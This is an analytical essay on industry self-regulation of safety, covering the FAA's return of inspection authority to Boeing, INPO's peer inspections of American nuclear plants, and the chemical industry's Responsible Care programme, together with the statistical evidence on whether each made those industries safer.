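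After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories. Its special audit recorded 23 examples of employees who didn't follow processes or weren't proficient, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). Boeing's chief financial officer admitted that the company had for years prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over "getting it done right".

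In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA had appointed the panel's 24 members a year before the accident, so the review didn't begin as a reaction to it. The members included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines and labour unions, as well as four from companies with their own ODAs, and each recommendation needed 18 votes. The panel described a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. It thought that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its ODA unit members by reorganising the unit, but that some remained, for instance through decisions about pay. Some employees also thought the new safety management system should run alongside the older safety processes without disturbing them. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone.

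### Alternate weeks

The Inspector General had recommended that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria" before it returned any authority to Boeing. The FAA agreed to set them by 30 September 2025. On 26 September the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing would resume issuing some certificates on 29 September, in alternate weeks. The agency said that it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and that the change would free inspectors to watch earlier stages of assembly.

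On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whether Boeing or the agency had issued the airworthiness certificates. The FAA allowed Boeing to issue them for every MAX and 787 from the following Monday. Neither announcement named the criteria Boeing had to meet.

Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors because the aircraft come from the same factories in the same months, so both sets should see aircraft of about the same average quality. If Boeing's employees had been approving aircraft without inspecting them properly, they would probably have recorded fewer problems than the FAA did. The result is therefore some evidence that they were inspecting properly, at least during the trial.

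The comparison is difficult to weigh as evidence because the FAA published no figures. The agency didn't say how many aircraft it and Boeing each inspected, how many problems they found, how serious these were, or how close the results had to be to count as comparable. It also didn't say whether Boeing could influence which aircraft came up for inspection in its own weeks. Before the FAA took over, Boeing could submit an aircraft for inspection at any time, and the agency introduced scheduling rules partly to stop this.

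Boeing's inspectors also knew that they were being evaluated and that their employer wanted the authority back. They may be less strict in a year, when a delivery is late and the FAA no longer inspects every other week. Unlike in Gujarat, where measurements were repeated, the FAA reported no independent second inspection of the same aircraft. Without one, similar results from Boeing and the FAA could mean that both caught most faults or that both missed the same ones.

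The trial may also include too few aircraft to show which inspectors are better at finding rare faults. Suppose, for illustration, that one MAX in 1,000 leaves the factory with a fault as serious as the missing bolts. Boeing could build about 340 MAX aircraft in eight months at the limit of 42 a month that the FAA had set by then. The chance that none of them would have the fault is about 71% (0.999^340), so the trial would most likely tell us nothing about which inspectors were better at finding it.

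The trial is even weaker evidence on whether Boeing should approve its own designs. An inspector checks whether a finished aircraft matches an approved design, and someone else can verify the result against the drawings. An engineer approving a new design has to judge whether its assumptions are right, such as how quickly a pilot will react to a fault nobody has seen before. Boeing makes this judgement once for each design, so there are no alternate weeks to compare, and a mistake may not become apparent until the aircraft is in service. MCAS would have passed a perfect final inspection because it worked as specified in the approved design.

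### Reactions and later events

View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post defending the decision, points out that Boeing did not gain the power to approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10 on its own. It says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, and argues that the agency should use its limited time on design judgements and production trends. The door plug accident supports this argument, since an FAA inspector at the end of the line didn't prevent it. But the post goes too far in taking the trial to suggest that direct FAA inspection adds no safety value. It also argues that Boeing has the strongest incentive to get safety right because its failures are so expensive. But a crash would have been ruinous before 2018 too, and Boeing still withheld the simulator result on MCAS.

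*FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026) presented the decision more sceptically, as a return to self-certification. This is partly right, though the FAA still sets the standard and can take the authority back. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, had already accused the FAA in 2024 of seeking to recreate the "permissive policies" that let Boeing sell flawed aircraft (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*).

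By early September 2026 Boeing had paid a $3.1 million FAA fine for quality violations, as Insurance Business' *Boeing has quietly paid its $3.1 million FAA over multiple quality variations* (2026) reports. When the FAA proposed the fine a year earlier, it said that a Boeing employee had pressured an ODA unit member to sign off on a MAX after the member had found that it didn't meet the standards. The violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, so they are better evidence of the culture Boeing was supposed to change than of its conduct since the return.

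In November the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, according to Ryan's *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (2026). The order covers 60 aircraft registered in the United States, according to UA.News' *FAA orders inspections of 60 Boeing 787s over fuel tank risk* (2026). Boeing either hadn't completed checks of the sealant in their centre fuel tanks or couldn't confirm that it had. Defective sealant could let a lightning strike ignite the fuel vapour. Boeing had issued its own instructions for these inspections in November 2025, weeks after the trial began, so most of the aircraft were probably built before the trial. They had still received airworthiness certificates without proof that Boeing had done a required check.

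Later that month, the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* described a new Inspector General audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The audit will examine the FAA's revised method of assessing risk. That method matters more now that the agency has given up the final inspection and has to decide where else in the factory to look.

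## The nuclear industry's peer inspections after Three Mile Island

Boeing's own employees checked its aircraft, whereas many of the people who inspect an American nuclear power plant work for other power companies. They inspect on behalf of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the industry founded in 1979 and still funds. No statute gives INPO its authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, separately licenses the plants, enforces the legal rules and can shut a plant down.

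### The accident and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a similar reactor, and the operators there had at first made the same mistake. They recovered in time, but nobody clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island about the incident.

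President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate the accident under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The utilities had started work on INPO before the commission reported. On 17 August 1979, more than two months earlier, industry representatives met NRC staff to discuss setting up the institute, according to a record by Mattson (1979), who led the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident. The commission then endorsed INPO as a body that could set standards and evaluate plants independently, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) recounts. Some accounts, including Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), instead trace INPO to the commission's recommendation.

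The utilities therefore acted without an order, but they were under pressure because a presidential commission and their regulator were both investigating. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) attributes members' support for the institute to their recognition that the actions of any one utility affect them all. Joseph Rees titled the best-known study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared fate.

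### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO writes its standards with its members. The standards go beyond the legal rules and are deliberately hard to meet consistently, so a plant can comply with every NRC requirement and still do badly in an INPO evaluation.

About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. They study the plant's data beforehand, then watch its staff at work, including operators handling emergencies in a simulator. The team includes INPO employees, reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities, an industry executive, and someone from the host company. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind. INPO also has about 300 staff and about 60 people on longer loans, according to Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview with an INPO executive.

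INPO's funding avoids one of the problems in the Gujarat audits, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A utility's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it owns, so it can't reward a lenient team with a bigger fee. There is still a conflict of interest, because the board consists of executives from the companies that INPO inspects, and a visiting operator knows that people from the host plant may one day inspect his own. But an accident at the host plant could damage his employer too, which gives him a reason to be strict that a hired auditor lacks.

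At the end of a visit, the team reports strengths and "areas for improvement". The company has to commit to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). It introduced these overall assessments in 1983 and gives each one privately to the company's chief executive. By 2007 it hadn't given a 5 for more than a decade. The number of plants with a 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant while the standards rose, so the grades are more useful for spotting weak plants than for measuring whether the industry has become safer.

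Chief executives must then attend a meeting where they discuss INPO's evaluations, Claims Journal reports, and those who run poorly performing stations must explain their problems and how they plan to fix them. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors, but less so at two of its coal-fired units. King and Lenox thought this kind of embarrassment in front of peers might make an industry code work without penalties.

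If embarrassment doesn't work, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. INPO can put a persistently weak plant under a special oversight board of INPO and industry executives. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership, but it had never done so by 2007.

Suspension from INPO would be expensive because a suspended utility would find it harder to get insurance. Most American nuclear operators insure their plants against property damage with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. INPO lets NEIL read its evaluation reports, and NEIL checks them for anything that might affect whether a member is insurable.

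The operators also share one another's losses. If NEIL's losses from an accident exceed its funds, it can charge its members retrospective premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, the owners of the other large reactors also have to contribute if the public's claims from an accident exceed the operator's own liability insurance. Each owner therefore has a direct financial reason to want the others inspected.

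Sharing losses can also make a company less careful, since others pay part of the cost of its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways insurers counter it, including monitoring their clients, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover them. INPO's inspections give NEIL much of the information it needs to do this.

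Two of INPO's other programmes address what went wrong in 1979, and one of them accredits training. Five members of a separate board, at most two of them from utilities, examine each plant's training programmes. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two stations, on probation for six months. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way to satisfy its own training rules and reviews the process every year. Gallier quotes the INPO executive Jeff Place as calling accreditation the one thing INPO does that is directly tied to NRC regulation. It is also the part of INPO's work that most resembles delegated certification.

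The other programme circulates warnings. American plants send INPO more than 2,000 reports of operating problems a year, or about 30 to 40 per station. INPO looks for problems that could recur elsewhere and alerts the other plants. When one station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, others could inspect their own generators before they failed. Members must act on the recommendations in INPO's most serious reports, and the inspection teams check that they have. If this system had existed in 1977, the operators at Three Mile Island would have been much more likely to hear about Davis-Besse's valve.

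### Peach Bottom, 1985–1989

INPO's methods had their hardest public test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant and co-owned it with three other utilities. Most details below come from a chronology by TMIA, a local campaign group critical of the plant. Many of the chronology's quotations from INPO come from a newsletter, because INPO's reports were confidential.

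In December 1985 INPO found that the plant's performance was still declining. Its inspectors listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved how staff did their jobs. They also saw operators reading unauthorised material. In January Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". He predicted that nothing would improve until the chairman personally told the organisation it had to change.

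The NRC's view of Peach Bottom was inconsistent. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 over the withdrawal of control rods, which regulate the chain reaction, and a senior official complained of complacency. Its annual report that same month described the plant's staff as well qualified, with a positive attitude to nuclear safety. A month later, the NRC told a congressional committee that the plant was among the ten most hazardous in the country.

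The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down on 31 March 1987, after control room operators had repeatedly slept on the job. They had also played video games and had rubber band fights. The order came more than 14 months after Pate's letter. INPO's inspectors had seen the problem clearly, and the company's leaders had known what the inspectors thought.

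Some of the problems were much older than the letter. Inspectors had noted in 1980 that the plant didn't keep its drawings and procedures up to date. INPO returned in October 1987, seven months into the shutdown, and found that 22 of the 23 drawings it checked in one control room were out of date, some by as many as 15 revisions. It also found more than 6,000 open maintenance requests and little sign that the company was holding its managers to account.

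INPO's pressure had probably failed for several reasons. The NRC told Congress that Philadelphia Electric was concentrating on building and starting up another plant, Limerick. INPO could criticise the company's chairman, but it couldn't fine him or close his plant, and because its criticism was private, shareholders and state officials couldn't add to the pressure. Suspending the company's membership might have threatened its insurance, but the company could reasonably doubt that INPO would take such a drastic step.

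While the NRC's order kept the plant shut, Philadelphia Electric had to spend an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity, and the state's utility commission ordered it to cut its rates by $37 million a year. The company also had to convince the NRC that it had fixed its management, and in October 1987 it announced a reorganisation. Pate attacked the plan in January 1988 for leaving the same ineffective managers in key positions. The company's president resigned within a month, and its chairman retired in April. TMIA attributes both departures to INPO's criticism.

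INPO had made much the same complaint two years earlier without this effect. The later report had this effect because the company now needed permission to run the plant, and damning criticism from its own industry made that permission harder to get. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

Peach Bottom is strong evidence that INPO could identify bad management before the regulator acted on it, and that identifying it wasn't enough. But the case may overstate how often private pressure fails, because INPO keeps it confidential when a chief executive fixes a plant after a bad report.

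### Evidence that plants became safer

American nuclear plants improved a great deal in the first three decades of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to INPO's own figures.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of full capacity | 63% at a typical plant | Above 91% at the median plant |
| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 6 at a typical plant | 0 at most plants |
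| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About a seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | About a seventh of the 1980s level |

The fall in scrams is the most useful of these figures for judging reactor safety, because each scram means something went wrong and relies on the safety equipment to work. Output mostly measures how well a plant makes electricity, though a plant that keeps breaking down will do badly on both measures.

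The United States has also had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it seems. Suppose 100 reactors run for 40 years, for a total of 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a 1 in 4,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of no meltdown in that time is about 37%. If the risk is ten times smaller, the chance is about 90%, so four decades without a meltdown would be unsurprising in either case.

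Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews about how the change came about. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. He calls this "communitarian" regulation, in which an industry develops a shared morality and its members hold one another to it. Interviews can help explain why executives took INPO seriously, which scram counts can't, but they are weaker evidence of how many scrams INPO prevented, particularly when the people who know most about INPO belong to the industry that created it.

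In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that, in the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even when its purpose was safety. This makes the claim more plausible, but a model's results depend on its assumptions about how plants respond to inspections.

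Comparing plants inside and outside INPO would provide better evidence, but this is impossible in the United States because INPO's members have always included every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant there.

### Rival explanations

The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island. These applied to the same plants in the same years as INPO's inspections, so the national figures don't show the separate effect of each. Newer equipment helped as well. INPO itself attributes part of the improvement in performance to utilities replacing leak-prone steam generators.

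Even without INPO, utilities would have had a financial reason to prevent scrams, whatever happened to the industry's reputation. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million, so six a year would cost a plant $60 million. The fall in scrams is therefore weak evidence that INPO overcame free-riding, though INPO may still have taught utilities how to prevent scrams.

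Changes of ownership offer a better test of financial incentives because they affected only some plants. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, which earned more when their plants ran more. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same period (a difference-in-differences method). She found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the buyers would neglect it. Her measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and initiating events, which are unplanned emergency shutdowns. In a summary for the London School of Economics (2014), she acknowledged that the estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare.

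Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the initiating events and corrected what they saw as problems in the data and method. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, but a result that depends on two years is fragile. The sales also can't explain any improvement in the 1980s, since the median sale took place in 2001. Because both groups of reactors belonged to INPO throughout, the comparison doesn't measure INPO's effect.

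A narrower example links INPO's work more closely to a specific result. In 2005, INPO's inspectors visited boiling water reactors, one of the two main American types, and found that some owners weren't properly following the industry's guidance on cracks inside the reactor vessel. INPO reported this to the industry, and its inspectors saw considerable improvement the following year. But INPO both made the criticism and judged the improvement, and a plant may improve after a bad report for other reasons.

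INPO probably made American plants safer. Several parts of its method could plausibly have improved safety, and its inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom. But nobody has convincingly measured how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO's members agree not to share evaluation reports outside the company. INPO argues that people speak more openly if a report won't end up in a newspaper, a lawsuit or a competitor's sales pitch. It does encourage plants to let the NRC read their results on site, and if INPO learns of a defect that the law requires someone to report, it has to make sure the defect is reported.

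State governments and the public have much less access. In September 1988, after months of persuasion had failed, Pennsylvania's governor ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over their files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and they reached an agreement in February 1989, almost two years after the plant's shutdown.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether INPO is too lenient. INPO now sorts plants into four categories by how closely it needs to watch them, and just under 70% are in the category that gets the least attention. Gallier reports that INPO wants to raise that share to 90% by 2030. It could reach the target by helping plants improve or by judging them more generously, and outsiders who can't see the evaluations would have trouble telling which it had done.

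The most serious case against INPO's inspections is Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 the plant's operator found that leakage from cracked tubes had badly corroded the head of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the operator to postpone the shutdown planned to check for the cracks.

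An NRC task force concluded that the corrosion was preventable. According to NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the agency, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. Such corrosion had occurred in two earlier cases, both in 1987. The failure was partly INPO's, because passing on lessons like these was one of its main jobs.

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so it's difficult to establish how it rated Davis-Besse in the years just before 2002. An indirect clue comes from the NRC's 1994 response to a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, which had compared the two organisations' assessments. The NRC admitted that specific findings might appear inconsistent, but concluded that its overall view of Davis-Besse was in "substantial agreement" with INPO's. In 1997 the NRC gave the plant its top rating for maintenance and engineering,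 the areas that should have caught the leak. If INPO still agreed with the NRC by then, both organisations had a high opinion of a plant that later had serious problems.

After the discovery, INPO blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, in a confidential report leaked to the *New York Times* (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). INPO told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, examine its own attitude to safety and investigate any abnormal condition it couldn't readily explain. In 2005 INPO based its inspection standards on a set of safety culture principles. These changes were sensible, but they came after the inspections had failed to prevent the corrosion.

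### An INPO for offshore oil

The BP Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the worst offshore oil spill in American history, led to a proposal to copy INPO. Two INPO officials spoke to the presidential commission investigating the spill. Claims Journal reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters the commission might recommend a similar body for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation. Morris argued that if such a body had existed, oil companies would have shared lessons about well pressure and drilling long before the accident.

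In its final report of January 2011, the commission recommended an industry safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. The oil companies adopted part of INPO's model without that separation when the American Petroleum Institute set up the industry's new safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, later that year. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power because it thinks doing so would undermine its objectivity.

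### Newcomers and fewer inspections in 2026

INPO developed among utilities that ran large, conventional reactors, but many of the companies now working on new reactors are startups that have never built one. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join as early as this year. Three others left the possibility open, two replied without saying whether they would join, and two didn't reply.

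A startup that stays out of INPO's supplier programme isn't quite doing the same thing as a utility that refuses inspection. The programme lets companies that design or supply plants exchange experience with INPO's members, and many of the startups are still years from selling electricity. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee very small commercial reactors. Startups also worry about revealing their designs, and INPO is negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some of them.

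Scott Morris, a former NRC official who now advises the industry, gave Camacho a less flattering explanation. He said startups question any expense that doesn't directly help them make money, and haven't yet seen the gains in reliability that convinced older companies. A startup with one small reactor may also have much less to lose than a utility with a dozen if an accident elsewhere turns the public against nuclear power. Du Pont was in the opposite position in the chemical industry.

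While INPO was trying to recruit these companies, the NRC was reducing its inspections. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners voted to scale back the inspection system. Combined with changes from 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections, this reduces the agency's baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the changes reflected the industry's high safety performance. He has also justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

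The NRC has a reasonable argument for some of this. Two resident inspectors will stay at each operating plant, and the agency says it's cutting work that took many hours and produced few findings. But an inspection can be useful even if it finds little. In the five-firm example earlier, the inspector never fined anyone because the threat of a fine kept every firm careful. Before the vote, an NRC employee also told CNN that the agency's inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant.

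One of the reduced inspections examines how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*, the commissioners instructed the NRC to do it every three years, with two inspectors instead of four and a narrower scope. This inspection becomes more important when a regulator relies more on the industry to police itself. INPO can't fully replace it, since Philadelphia Electric disregarded INPO's warnings until the NRC closed its plant.

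In July 2026 TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full operating member. The NRC gave it a construction permit in March, but it will still need an operating licence. The companies in the federal pilot can instead get authorisation from the Department of Energy. The trade magazine POWER reported that one of them, Antares, has become the first in the pilot to start a chain reaction, though without producing significant power. Antares wasn't in the supplier programme in April. When Gallier asked in January what INPO would do about the pilot reactors, Place said it hadn't yet decided on any specific support.

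## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The gas spread over the surrounding neighbourhoods and killed thousands of people. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and some are as high as 20,000. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant.

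Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that shares in other chemical companies also lost value after the Bhopal accident. In polls that King and Lenox cite, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, adds that chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public heard about the risks of their products and rarely noticed the benefits. Drug companies also make chemicals, and side effects kill many people, but patients can feel a medicine working, and the drug industry saw no need for a code.

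Canada's chemical producers started Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, took it up in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association renamed itself the American Chemistry Council in 2000. By then, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions of the programme.

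### What members promised

Every member of the American association had to adopt Responsible Care. It consisted of ten general principles and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), employees' health and safety, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products.

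Members promised to take certain actions, but not to achieve any particular result. Under the pollution code, a company had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose which ones to reduce and by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. The distribution code similarly required measures "appropriate to the risk level" and let each company judge what was appropriate.

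At first the association set no deadline for putting the codes into practice. Members sent in yearly self-assessments, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any one company was doing. From 1994 a member could ask for outside verification. A team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, interviewed the company's staff and confirmed that it had the right systems. If the codes required a plan for chemical spills on the road, the team checked that the company had written one, but not whether it would work.

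The association became stricter later in the decade. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and it began passing the names of slow companies to a committee of its board. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. From 1998 each company had to set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of the codes and send them the ranking. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone. However, Nash reports that some companies apparently resigned under the pressure.

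### Members' emissions

Congress had made the programme unusually easy to test. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers both members and non-members.

King and Lenox used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, rising to 160 by 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would typically release each year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

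Companies that depended more on the industry's reputation were more likely to be members. Members were larger, concentrated more on chemicals, and had names that more business students recognised in a survey. But they also released more pollution than similar non-members and tended to work in more polluting branches of the industry. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although members may just have reported their releases more thoroughly.

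After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, which meant estimating the effect only from companies that joined or left. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not sped it up.

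King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly improvement in total releases rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. They suggest that outside pressure may have shifted to non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions even if Responsible Care had caused none of them.

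### Firms choose whether to join

Comparisons between members and non-members have a statistical problem, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose the code has no effect, and that ten careful companies cut their emissions by 6% a year while ten struggling companies cut theirs by 2%. The code will seem to slow reductions by 4 percentage points a year if the struggling companies join, and to speed them up by the same amount if the careful ones join instead.

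King and Lenox dealt with this by controlling for size, sector and past emissions, and then by looking at companies that changed status. Few companies did, so the second method is imprecise. Their estimates of plant size also relied on companies' reports of yearly changes in production, which were often careless. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

These criticisms come from *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, who used instrumental variables instead. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care but has no other effect on pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company because it has to do some of the required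 work anyway. Dow's other plants then become members too, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure, and the change in pollution there should show the effect of membership. For samples that included single-plant companies, they used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by 4% a year on average, so an increase of this size would cancel three to four years of reductions. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of the plant, rose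 by 15.1%, so growth at members' plants doesn't explain the result.

The estimate depends on the claim that conditions in New Jersey don't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. If Dow developed a cleaner process at one plant and then used it at the other, the method would overstate the benefits of Responsible Care. If local pressure led Dow to move its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the programme. The economists tested their instruments statistically, but such tests can't rule out every problem of this kind.

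The size of the harm is also less certain than the published figure suggests. In the earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the economists found no average effect on pollution intensity in most of their estimates and an increase of 7–9% in a few. A small group of plants polluted less because of the programme, but a much larger group polluted more. Neither version shows an average reduction, and King and Lenox hadn't found one with a different method. The evidence that the early programme failed to reduce its members' pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

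### Expulsion and reputation

In 2003 Lenox and Nash examined whether other industries' codes also attracted the dirtiest companies. They studied more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper, whose trade associations ran four programmes. As Lenox summarises the results, companies that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection, unlike the less successful ones, had a history of expelling members who didn't comply.

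This fits the theory well, but Lenox calls the link to expulsion speculation, and there are only four programmes to compare. The codes also differed in other ways. The textile industry's code, for instance, was optional, and the third or so of the association's members that adopted it tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an association whose members are mostly clean can more easily expel the few that aren't.

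Responsible Care seems to have done more for the industry's reputation than for its emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed the programme. King and Lenox suggest why a code might have this effect without reducing pollution. Chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing what people think. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch, by contrast, are protecting the fish they live on, so they would all be ruined if they only pretended to comply.

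### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Employers had to report these accidents to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

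Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 for other plants. But members may have had more dangerous plants to begin with, so the economists again needed an instrument. They chose the share of a company's releases made up of certain hazardous air pollutants that the Clean Air Act strictly controls, and they explain why in a slide presentation of the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. A company that mostly releases those pollutants has to reduce them anyway, so it gives up little by also promising to do so under Responsible Care. The equipment that cleans the exhaust gas doesn't stop a worker from falling or a vessel from bursting. The economists therefore assumed that this share would affect whether a company joined, but not how many accidents it had.

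They used the model to predict how many accidents the members' plants would have had with and without the programme.

| Type of accident | Per 100 member plants a year, without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process-safety accidents and those involving violations related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

This would mean that Responsible Care prevented 69% of its members' accidents, but the numbers are hard to believe. The model predicts that without the programme, the accidents in the second row would have been more frequent than those in the first, which is impossible because they are a subset of them. The first row also implies that without the programme, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as non-members' plants actually were. The reductions in the first two rows are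 statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant at all.

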